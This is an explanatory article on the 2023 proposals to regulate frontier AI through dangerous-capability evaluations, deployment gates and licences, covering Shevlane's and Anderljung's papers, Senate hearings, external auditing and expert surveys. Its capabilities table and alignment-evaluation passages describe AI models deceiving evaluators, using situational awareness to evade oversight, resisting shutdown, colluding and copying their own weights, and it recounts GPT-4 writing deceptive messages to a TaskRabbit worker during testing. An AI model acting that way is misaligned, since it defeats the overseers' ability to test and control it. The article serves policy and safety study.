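# The 2023 proposals to regulate frontier AI through dangerous-capability tests, licences and deployment gates

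## Which papers proposed regulating frontier AI in 2023, and why then?

In 2023 researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks published a series of papers on how to control the most capable AI models. They proposed that developers should test these models for abilities that could do great harm, and that the results should determine whether a developer may continue training a model or release it. Some also proposed that developers should need a government's permission. Two of the papers are central. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described the tests and the decisions that would depend on them. Six weeks later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out how a government might make the testing compulsory.

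In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt had already proposed a federal agency, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that would keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had proved them safe.

### The basic terms

A model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. A language model usually starts training by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, with the numbers adjusted to improve its predictions. The resulting model can also answer questions, translate and write computer code. Researchers call it a *foundation model* because developers train it on broad data and can then adapt it to a wide range of tasks. One way to adapt it is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on material for a particular task. Anderljung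 and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned a language model on labelled examples of propaganda so that it could detect propaganda.

*Training computation*, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It matters to regulators because models have tended to improve fairly smoothly as developers used more of it, and because few companies can afford the largest training runs. Regulators can therefore set a *compute threshold*, which applies a rule to any model whose training took more than a stated number of operations. Anderljung and colleagues mention 10^26 FLOP as a figure that perhaps no model trained by mid-2023 had reached.

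A *model evaluation* is an empirical test of what a model is like. Developers already ran evaluations for racial and gender bias, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add two kinds. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, for instance find a flaw in a computer system and write the code to exploit it. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown. (Anderljung and colleagues have a related test for controllability.)

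Several other terms concern how much one can trust such a test. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. Just telling a language model to reason step by step can raise its scores, so testers who make little effort will miss some of what the model can do. *Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's chance of causing harm, compared with the tools they already have. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which Shevlane and colleagues list as a dangerous capability under the name "situational awareness". *External scrutiny* is testing or auditing by people outside the company that built the model.

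A *deployment gate* is a rule that bars developers from releasing a model until they have met stated conditions, usually test results and safeguards. A *licence* is government permission to train or release a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a similar proposal, defines *approval regulation* as a scheme in which a firm cannot sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. Governments regulate medicines and aircraft this way. An *open-weight release* is the publication of a model's parameters, which lets anyone run and modify the model. Nobody can undo such a release, so a deployment gate has to apply before it happens.

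In this literature, a *frontier model* is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The two central papers define the term differently. Shevlane and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is close to or beyond the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have dangerous capabilities. They say "could" because most of what they propose has to happen before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They exclude narrow systems, such as a model built only to find toxic molecules, because they think more targeted laws suit those better. They also admit that their definition is too imprecise to put into a regulation.

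### From GPT-4 to the Senate

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Before the release, it let outsiders test the model, including the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. GPT-4 was ineffective at this, according to OpenAI's system card, the technical document published with the model. The evaluators had not fine-tuned the model for the task and had not seen the final version. The test was nonetheless a dangerous-capability evaluation by an outside body before a release, though a rough one, and the non-profit's founder, Paul Christiano, later co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. No law required OpenAI to arrange the test or act on the result.

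A week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 19 April, a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity discussed a pause with Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Senator Mike Rounds said a pause was the greater risk because rivals would use it to get ahead, and Matheny said an international pause would be close to impossible to verify. But when asked what Congress should do that it had failed to do for the internet, Matheny answered, "I think we need a licensing regime". He said the government should be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to demand guarantees of security before deployment.

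Matheny asked for licences aloud, but his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), did not ask for licences to build or release models. It called for strong export controls on advanced AI chips, and for defence contracts that would require cloud providers and AI developers to screen their customers, and developers to guard large models against theft. Companies would also have to report large computing clusters, training runs and models to the government, with suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters respectively. The statement listed general methods for evaluating the safety of AI systems before deployment under "potential moon shots" for the Defense Department to fund, so Matheny regarded the tests on which a licence would presumably rest as a long-range research project.

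The better-known hearing took place on 16 May, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified alongside Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from a commission, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. "Yeah. We've been calling for this", Altman replied, and he agreed that the agency should be able to revoke the licence. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for concrete rules, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as reported in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Marcus asked for a safety review like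 the FDA's before any widespread release, and for a monitoring agency with the power to recall products afterwards.

Montgomery disagreed. IBM saw no need for a new agency because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and it wanted rules for the uses of AI rather than for the technology. When pressed, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. The next day, Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, said Altman's proposals were consistent with other expert assessments but asked which metrics would determine whether a company needs a licence to train a model (CNAS, 2023). Altman had suggested "scale of capabilities", but there was no settled way to measure it.

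Altman was less enthusiastic about regulation when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as very different from what he had said two years before.

The two central papers were not replies to these hearings, though the second draws on the testimony. Google DeepMind announced the first on 25 May, nine days after Altman spoke, which was too soon for a paper with 21 authors to have been a response. In the second, which OpenAI posted on 6 July, Anderljung and colleagues quote Matheny's call for licences and cite the 16 May hearing to support their own section on licensing.

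Later that month the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and on 25 July the same Judiciary subcommittee met again, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. In Tech Policy Press' transcript of that session, a senator says he sees a bipartisan consensus forming on several possible rules, including independent third-party testing and licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law on 7 September. President Biden's executive order on AI, which included reporting duties for developers, followed at the end of October.

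### Why the papers looked at the model itself

Most AI regulation under discussion in early 2023 dealt with particular uses. The draft EU AI Act, for example, put its strictest duties on "high-risk" applications, and Montgomery praised it for that. Both central papers argue that regulating uses is not enough, because a sufficiently capable model can do damage in a setting that no legislator would have marked as risky. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for intervening earlier, and new evidence supported each of them in 2023.

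The first reason is that capabilities can appear without warning. Performance on the training objective improves smoothly with compute, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear suddenly, though researchers disputed this even then, as the paper acknowledges. Users also kept finding new abilities in models long after release. The second reason is that people kept finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that got round a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

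The third is that models spread, and the evidence for this was only months old. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and gave its weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. In March a Stanford group spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. The copy fell short of ChatGPT, according to a footnote in the paper, but the leak alone showed that a developer could lose control of a model within days.

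Anderljung and colleagues were concerned about the next generation of models. They say that the models in use in 2023 did not appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks, and that licensing them could be an excessive burden. In a summary of the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call the probability that next-generation models would be dangerous "ambiguous" but high enough to justify targeted regulation. They expected the rules to apply to only a handful of companies, because a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars in compute.

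### The papers of 2023

Other papers in 2023 also proposed making the training or release of frontier models conditional on a test result or permission. This group excludes testimony, draft laws and proposals for reporting alone.

Three days before Google DeepMind announced the first central paper, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. Microsoft published *Governing AI* the same week. In August, Robert Trager and colleagues published *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which proposed a system that would in effect license countries rather than companies. Three more papers appeared in September: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which the company made commitments about its own conduct; *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues; and *Coordinated Pausing* by Jide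 Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In October, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. In December, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop published *Safe Before Sale*, a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA.

| Paper | Month (2023) | Authors' institutions | Proposed gate | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | May | OpenAI | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment above a capability or compute threshold | An international authority |
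| Shevlane and colleagues | May | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities, think tanks | Evaluation results inform or bind decisions to train and release | The developer; later perhaps an auditor or regulator |
| Microsoft | May | Microsoft | Licence for highly capable models | A government agency |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere For AI, universities, think tanks, a law firm | Risk assessment before release; possibly a licence to release or develop | The developer, under a supervisory or licensing authority |
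| Trager and colleagues | August | University of Oxford, Centre for the Governance of AI, others | Certificate for a country's AI oversight, as a condition of trade | An international organisation |
| Anthropic | September | Anthropic | No further scaling or release until safeguards match the test results | The developer |
| Seger and colleagues | September | Centre for the Governance of AI, others | Risk assessment before an open-weight release | The developer |
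| Alaga and Schuett | September | Centre for the Governance of AI | Pause after a model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation | Developers jointly, an auditor or a regulator |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | October | Universities in several countries | Licences for development; pauses if worrying capabilities appear | Governments |
| Stein and Dunlop | December | Ada Lovelace Institute | Approval before a model goes on the market | A regulator |

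### Who wrote the two central papers

Many of the institutions appear in more than one row, and the two central papers also share authors. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* has 21 authors and *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24. Seven people are authors on both: Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Shahar Avin of Cambridge, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, Jade Leung of OpenAI, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Four more of the first paper's authors (Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Toby Shevlane) are acknowledged in the second for giving feedback. More than half of the first paper's authors therefore contributed in some way to the second, so the papers' agreement did not come from two independent groups.

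The first paper is largely the work of AI developers. Ten of its authors listed Google DeepMind as their employer, two listed OpenAI, and one, Clark, listed Anthropic. Shevlane (2023) announced it in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* as Google DeepMind research with outside co-authors, who included Christiano and the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second paper had a wider range of authors, including an economist (Anton Korinek), two people from the law firm Akin Gump and several from policy think tanks. Eight of its 24 authors listed a developer or a developer's research arm among their affiliations: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

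The companies had not necessarily agreed to licensing. A note under the author list of *Frontier AI Regulation* states that authorship does not mean that an individual or their employer endorses every claim in the paper. The paper has 24 authors and covers options from voluntary certification to licences for development, so some of them probably objected to parts of it, though the note does not record who objected to what.

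Readers might also wonder whether the companies were helping to write rules that would suit them. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager raised this concern in their summary of the paper, noting that some co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. They called suspicion of bias "healthy" and asked readers to take little in the paper for granted.

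## What did the papers want tested, and what would a test result decide?

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and alignment, and to use the results in a risk assessment that would inform decisions about training, release, reporting and security.

The paper says these assessments would "inform (or bind)" the decisions. The difference matters because a developer that only has to consider a bad result can still release the model. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, went further by sorting models into four levels of risk and attaching a release rule to each, though whether the rules would have had legal force depended on the licensing scheme or regulator behind them.

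### What counts as extreme, and what counts as dangerous

Shevlane and colleagues call a risk "extreme" if the harm would be very large even relative to how widely people use the model. They suggest harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. They also include severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, or a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse. The last example is an odd one to list with war. People can count deaths and dollars, at least afterwards, but they have no agreed way to measure the quality of public discourse, and many thought it had eroded badly before language models arrived.

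The definition leaves out harm from models that do important work incompetently, which existing accuracy tests address. It also leaves out what the authors call structural risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with the wider economy and society, so testing a model reveals little about them.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and describes the list as incomplete:

| Capability | What the model might be able to do |
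|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in computer systems, exploit them and evade detection; as a coding assistant, plant subtle bugs for later use |
| Deception | Construct believable lies, predict their effect and keep track of what to withhold; impersonate a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and talk them into things they would not otherwise do |
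| Political strategy | Plan well enough to gain and use political influence in situations with many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones, for instance with usable instructions for a bioweapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many interdependent steps, in unfamiliar settings, and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks, or greatly speed up people who do so |
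| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and real use apart; know facts about itself, such as which company trained it |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its computer environment, earn money, rent computing power and copy its own weights elsewhere |

Most of these capabilities would help someone to attack or influence other people, but situational awareness would mainly help a misaligned model to evade human oversight. The list omits generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although those could contribute to harm too. The distinction is imprecise, since long-horizon planning is on the list but is also something customers would want in an assistant.

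Some of the tests already existed in rough form. Google DeepMind was developing "Make-me-say", a harmless stand-in for manipulation in which a language model has to get a person who doesn't know about the game to say a particular word in conversation. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4, it had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs.

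A model does not need all nine capabilities to be dangerous. The worst scenarios combine several capabilities, but the user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply some of them. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Testers then do not have to estimate how likely a terrorist is to get hold of the model.

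A model can therefore pass every alignment evaluation and still count as highly dangerous. A developer that wants to release such a model needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. Alignment evaluations are supposed to provide that assurance by checking whether a model pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against human interests. They also check whether it holds out against malicious users. The authors expected these evaluations to be harder to build than capability tests.

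### From the first small model to the released one

Testing starts before a large training run, when the developer can examine weaker models from earlier runs or small preparatory experiments and try to forecast what the larger model will be like. This includes looking for unwanted traits that get worse as models grow. The forecast goes into a training risk assessment, which is used to decide whether the run should start and in what form.

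During the training run, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals. If a result is concerning enough, the developer should delay a planned run or pause one in progress. The developer then tries to work out why the capability or misalignment appeared. It can change the data, the model's design or the training tasks, or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues warn that the changes should fix the underlying problem, not just improve the test score.

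In a footnote, the paper advises developers not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, and to have other useful work ready for the computers that a pause would leave idle. This is one of the more realistic parts of the plan, because a company that has already sold the product and has thousands of expensive chips sitting unused will find it hard to see any test result as concerning enough to justify a pause.

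Once training is finished, the results go into a deployment risk assessment, which must determine whether the model is safe to release and, if so, with which guardrails. Short of a full release, the developer can limit the number of users, forbid certain uses, let the model answer questions but not carry out tasks on its own, withhold tools such as web browsing or code execution, or refuse to let customers fine-tune it. A developer worried about a model's hacking skills might start by not letting it run code. But the authors add that even a restricted release could pose extreme risks if the model is capable enough and badly enough aligned.

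They expected a safe release to be gradual, with access widening as evidence of safety built up. They also suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release, including how long outsiders get access.

Testing continues after release because users find applications and prompts that the developer did not think of. The developer monitors how the model behaves and designs new tests based on what it sees. It also evaluates risky updates before launching them, and a large enough update might go through the whole process again. The paper suggests measuring an update's size by the amount of extra training, as a percentage of the original, or by the improvement on key benchmarks. The paper's ideal is "continuous deployment review", in which the developer can restrict or end a deployment at any time. If a release proves unsafe in a way that could have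 been recognised beforehand, outsiders could audit how the company made the decision.

The same could apply to models used only inside the company that developed them. Its engineers might use a new model as a coding assistant, and a model able to insert subtle vulnerabilities into their code could do damage.

Test results would also affect security and reporting. A model that might have dangerous capabilities would need stronger protection, including isolation from other systems and approval by two people for any change to the infrastructure. The authors tell developers to plan for attacks by staff, by outsiders and by the model itself. Developers would report worrying results to other developers, third parties or regulators, and a regulator could eventually keep a list of high-risk or banned training methods.

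The workflow does not set a threshold, such as a number of successful hacks or a test score, at which a result becomes "sufficiently concerning". That is understandable for May 2023, when few of the tests existed. But two developers could get the same result from the same evaluation, and one could pause while the other carried on, with both claiming to follow the paper.

### Four risk levels and their release rules

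Anderljung and colleagues filled part of this gap by linking assessed risk to specific release rules. They too wanted two assessments, one for dangerous capabilities and one for controllability, which is how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. Controllability is broader than Shevlane's alignment and covers everyday faults, such as invented facts and unintentionally toxic text, as well as the possibility that a model deceives its evaluators about what it can do.

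Developers would test for dangerous capabilities during training, on copies of the unfinished model, and again immediately afterwards. Whether a capability counts as dangerous depends on uplift, so a model that only repeats easily found instructions for making a weapon would not qualify. The assessment should also take account of society's defences. The result places the model at one of four levels:

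| Assessed risk | Release rule | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra restrictions from frontier AI regulation | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Release with careful monitoring and limits on transferring the weights to high-risk parties; possible move to "no severe risk" after, say, 12 months | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a human but has no new insights |
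| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Release with state-of-the-art guardrails, whose reliability the developer also tests | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them |
| Severe risks that nobody can mitigate with enough confidence | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture |

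A model qualifies for the top row only if it is "incredibly unlikely" to pose severe risks, even if people substantially enhance it after release. Few developers could honestly say that about a new state-of-the-art model, because nobody knows what capabilities later fine-tuning or new tools will add. Many new models would presumably start in the second row.

The rule there is fairly lenient. The developer may release the model and monitors it closely. After perhaps a year without clear evidence of severe risk, the developer can have it reclassified as safe. A year of use is useful evidence because large numbers of users find things that testers missed. It is weaker evidence about the worst harms, because someone who discovers that a model helps design a pathogen is unlikely to report it.

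Monitoring is not the only check during that year. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, to take account of new ways of getting more out of the model. They should do the same before any large update. If the level changes, the guardrails should change promptly too. (Both the 12 months and the three months are examples, and the authors do not derive either figure.)

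All this works only if the developer can still control the model, so the authors want developers to be able to withdraw one at short notice. One way to keep that ability is to withhold the weights until publishing them appears sufficiently safe. The authors add in a footnote that developers should avoid uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. If a hospital came to depend on a model for urgent decisions, for instance, switching it off could harm patients.

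At the bottom level, developers should consult closely with independent safety experts on any further experiments, which might need a regulator's approval. They would also have to consider destroying the model, a very expensive asset.

### The vaccine assistant

The paper covers the vaccine assistant in a single table row, but its other rules are detailed enough to show roughly how a developer would handle such a model.

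The assistant is a general-purpose model that can help generate new vaccines. Without significant safeguards, it can also predict the genotypes of pathogens that would escape the immunity a vaccine provides. Testers would first have to discover this second ability, and they might miss it if they only prompted the finished product. They would need to fine-tune the model, give it the tools a biologist would use, and try a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

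If the assistant has the ability, the next step is to measure uplift, which is how much better a person can predict an escape variant with the assistant than with published research and existing software. If the person does hardly any better, the capability does not count as dangerous under the paper's test.

Testers then assess controllability by asking the model directly for escape variants, checking whether it refuses, and trying to get round the refusal. Vaccine designers have good reasons to ask which variants might defeat a new vaccine, so a filter that blocks this question from someone planning an attack also blocks it from the people the product is for.

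The model therefore belongs on the third level, with some severe risks and some safe uses. That level's safeguards suit the problem quite well, since several of them depend on who is using the model. The developer could verify its customers' identities, limit the service to beneficial applications such as vaccine research, restrict fine-tuning and closely monitor what people do with the model. It would also have to test whether those safeguards work. It could not publish the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

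The assistant could move to the fourth level by gaining abilities. An update that let it design new pathogens, combined with a tool for ordering their manufacture, would bring it close to the paper's example of a model nobody should release. It could also move there without changing, because the fourth level covers risks that a developer cannot mitigate with sufficiently high confidence. If outsiders found a reliable way past the customer checks or the refusals, the same model would no longer qualify for release.

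A model's assessed risk could fall if society became better at stopping outbreaks, or if the same predictions became easy to get elsewhere. In the second case, the assessed risk could fall even as the world became more dangerous. If a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could use that one, so the first model would provide less uplift and be assessed as less risky.

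Under the rule in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, the assistant would probably count as highly dangerous from the start. It cannot make a virus by itself, but Shevlane and colleagues allow for the user to supply missing skills, as a trained virologist could here. Both papers would then call for similar, very strong controls before any release.

### Who would run the tests

Shevlane and colleagues expect evaluations to come from the developer's own staff, from outside researchers with access to the model, and from independent auditors who would judge whether the model is safe to train or release. They say there is "no substitute" for internal testing, because employees know how the model was built and can examine it more closely than someone who only sends it queries. They suggest that the internal testers should be independent of the teams building the model and report directly to the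 company's leaders.

In the diagram that Shevlane published with the announcement, external evaluation starts later than the developer's own, in the period between training and release. The paper says that an auditor or regulator might one day have to approve a risky training run, but only once governance regimes are "mature".

A company that tests its own product has a reason not to look too hard for problems. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, November 2023) sets out six requirements for effective outside testing, under the acronym ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise. Three of its ten authors had also co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*.

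Testers need more access than a chat window gives them. They should be able to fine-tune the model, query the "base" version that lacks safety training, study earlier versions and see the developer's internal test results. They may also need to examine the model's internal workings. But giving more people this access raises the chance that the model, or the knowledge of how to build it, will leak. The proposed solution is to let testers work on the model through a controlled connection, without receiving a copy of the weights.

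The authors use "a searching attitude" to mean that testers should actively look for problems, not just work through a checklist. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, and a developer could similarly tune a model to a fixed set of questions. The authors compare good testers to scientists more than to auditors. They recommend having several teams test the same model, ideally with rewards for exposing flaws, and protecting testers from legal retaliation.

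Scrutiny should be proportional to risk, as in aviation, where an altered version of an existing aircraft faces less scrutiny than a new design. But nobody knows exactly how capable an AI model is until someone has tested it, so regulators would have to set the initial level of scrutiny from predictions based on earlier models, then adjust it.

Independence is the most demanding of the six. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues want developers to give up some control over who the testers are, who pays them, what they may investigate and how, what access they get, and what happens to the results. A company that kept only its control over access could still block the whole exercise, and one that kept only its control over publication could withhold the findings. The paper cites the energy company Enron, whose external auditors failed to report a continuing fraud, partly because they were not independent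 of its management.

Testers also need money, computing power and, above all, time. The authors attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to rushed certification, and recommend at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before frontier models are released. They note that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before its release, so one company had already done something similar voluntarily. The recommendation is still stricter than that precedent, because six months of evaluation does not necessarily mean six months of access for outsiders.

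In some fields, the private sector may lack the last requirement, expertise. Judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes knowledge that perhaps only a few people in government have, so the authors want governments to lend their specialists.

Unlike Shevlane's diagram, the framework involves outsiders during development. They would help to decide whether a model should be trained, test it regularly during training and assess whether the company's safety measures were still adequate. They would keep assessing the model after release, and their findings could lead to tighter safeguards or a recall.

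By 2026 outside testing had become more common, but developers largely set the terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an April review, reports little consensus on how outsiders should test, what they should cover, or how anyone should disclose and act on the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of audit assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and the top two are not yet feasible. Developers usually grant access to non-public information under private contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The ASPIRE framework had asked them to give up much the same powers. Four of the framework's ten authors also worked on the 2026 auditing paper, so the paper is partly an unfavourable assessment of their own proposal.

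### What 51 experts agreed on

The papers could also point to a survey that seemed to show near-unanimous support for testing. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023 whether "AGI labs", companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, should do each of 50 things. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

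The researchers, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, chose the relevant sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by criteria such as publications and job roles, and also considered who was likely to take part. This made it a purposive sample, meaning that they selected people for their knowledge instead of drawing them at random. They invited 92 people and 51 replied, about half of whom worked at AI developers.

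Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98 per cent) somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and nobody disagreed. Risk assessments before release, third-party audits and red-teaming also had 98 per cent agreement.

The figure is less impressive next to the others, because the average statement won 85 per cent agreement. Only one of the 50, that labs should notify each other before releasing powerful models, failed to get a majority. The statements were abstract, which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge probably raised agreement. A statement that companies should test for dangerous capabilities is easy to agree with when it doesn't specify which tests, how much they cost or what happens after a bad result.

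Lab employees agreed with the statements more, on average, than academics or people from civil society. The researchers had drawn some of the statements from what labs were already doing or planning, so this agreement doesn't necessarily show that the companies were ready for strict rules. Lab employees were also the least keen on notifying a government before release, although the groups were too small for that difference to be statistically significant.

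A bigger problem with the sample is that it overlaps heavily with the people making the proposals. Schuett and colleagues say that their selection was probably biased towards experts they knew, and that future surveys should include people from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 co-wrote at least one of the two central papers. Jason Matheny, who had called for licensing in the Senate a week before the survey opened, also responded. Anderljung and colleagues cite the 98 per cent in support of their safety standards, but at least seven of their 24 authors had answered the survey, and two more had helped to run it.

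The survey shows that people working on the problem, including many at the companies concerned, had few objections in principle to testing for dangerous capabilities. It cannot show that experts in general agreed, and it provides no evidence that the tests would work. It also did not ask whether a government should make the tests compulsory.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) later surveyed a different mix of people for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Their 76 experts worked in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons risks and discrimination, and only 7.9 per cent came from industry. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 86 per cent agreed that risk assessments before release would be effective, and 62 to 87 per cent said the same of third-party audits before release. These majorities are well below the earlier survey's 98 per cent,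 but the figures are not directly comparable, because Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure would reduce a particular risk, assuming that the law required it and competent regulators oversaw it.

Both surveys found somewhat less support for letting a result stop a model. Uuk and colleagues also asked about red lines, set by a third party, that would immediately halt development or release, and 51 to 78 per cent thought these would be effective. In the 2023 survey, 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Lab employees agreed less strongly, scoring it 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2 against 1.9 for other respondents, though again the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues noted that it was still unclear exactly what a lab should do when it found such a capability.

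## How would a licence for frontier models have worked, and what were the objections?

Anderljung and colleagues thought governments would have to step in because companies' voluntary promises would probably be too weak. They wanted governments to help develop safety standards, find out what developers were doing, and make developers meet the standards. A licence was the strictest enforcement tool they considered, and they had serious reservations about it.

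### From three problems to three building blocks

The argument rests on three problems that make each other worse: unexpected capabilities, unreliable safeguards and rapid spread. A developer cannot guard against an ability it has not discovered, and it can do very little about one it discovers after other people have copied the model.

A regulator that oversees only particular uses of AI can inspect hospitals and power companies, because it knows who they are and they want to stay in business. But it cannot use inspections to control a criminal who discovers that a general-purpose model is good at breaking into computers.

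Running a model costs much less than training it, so far more people could misuse a leading model than could build one. Keeping a model's weights private slows the spread of its capabilities but doesn't stop it. According to Anderljung and colleagues, other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one or two years. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, in November 2020, and two years later an outside group published one that was about as good. DeepMind had built a language model that beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Anderljung and colleagues warn that these cases may not be typical. If they are roughly typical, a rule that holds back one developer will often delay a capability by a year or two but won't prevent it permanently.

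The proposed regulation had three parts, starting with safety standards, because a government cannot enforce a general instruction to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups. The practices that worked could become national and international standards, and eventually law. Governments could speed this up by funding research, giving academics computing power and demanding better evidence of safety for the high-stakes AI systems they buy. The most important standard would cover tests for dangerous capabilities, but Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet had a robust and comprehensive set of these tests.

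Regulators also need to know what is happening inside AI companies. They could invite developers to disclose information, require regular reports, send in auditors and protect employees who report dangers. Compulsory reporting is common in other industries. A 1934 US law, for example, requires public companies to publish financial information every quarter and every year. But reports about frontier models would be worth stealing, so "Frontier AI Regulation" recommends that regulators collect only what they clearly need, limit how long they keep it and let few people see it.

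The last building block is compliance, and this is where the licence comes in.

### Three ways to make developers comply

Anderljung and colleagues compare three routes, which a government could also combine:

| Route | What the developer has to do | What happens if it breaks the standards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certification | Nothing, unless it chooses to join and let others assess it | It may lose its certificate and some customers | A reckless developer can stay out |
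| Supervisory authority | Meet the standards, without asking permission first | The authority can name it, fine it or bar it from the market | The penalty comes after the breach |
| Licence | Show that it meets the standards before it releases a model, and perhaps before it trains one | It gets no licence, or loses the one it has | Careful developers also bear the cost and delay |

Voluntary certification is the easiest option to start. "Frontier AI Regulation" argues that it would not be enough for frontier models, but wants governments to encourage it because it produces auditors and working methods that a stricter system would need later. European product law has relied on standards in a similar way since the 1980s, with legislators setting general requirements and standards supplying the technical detail.

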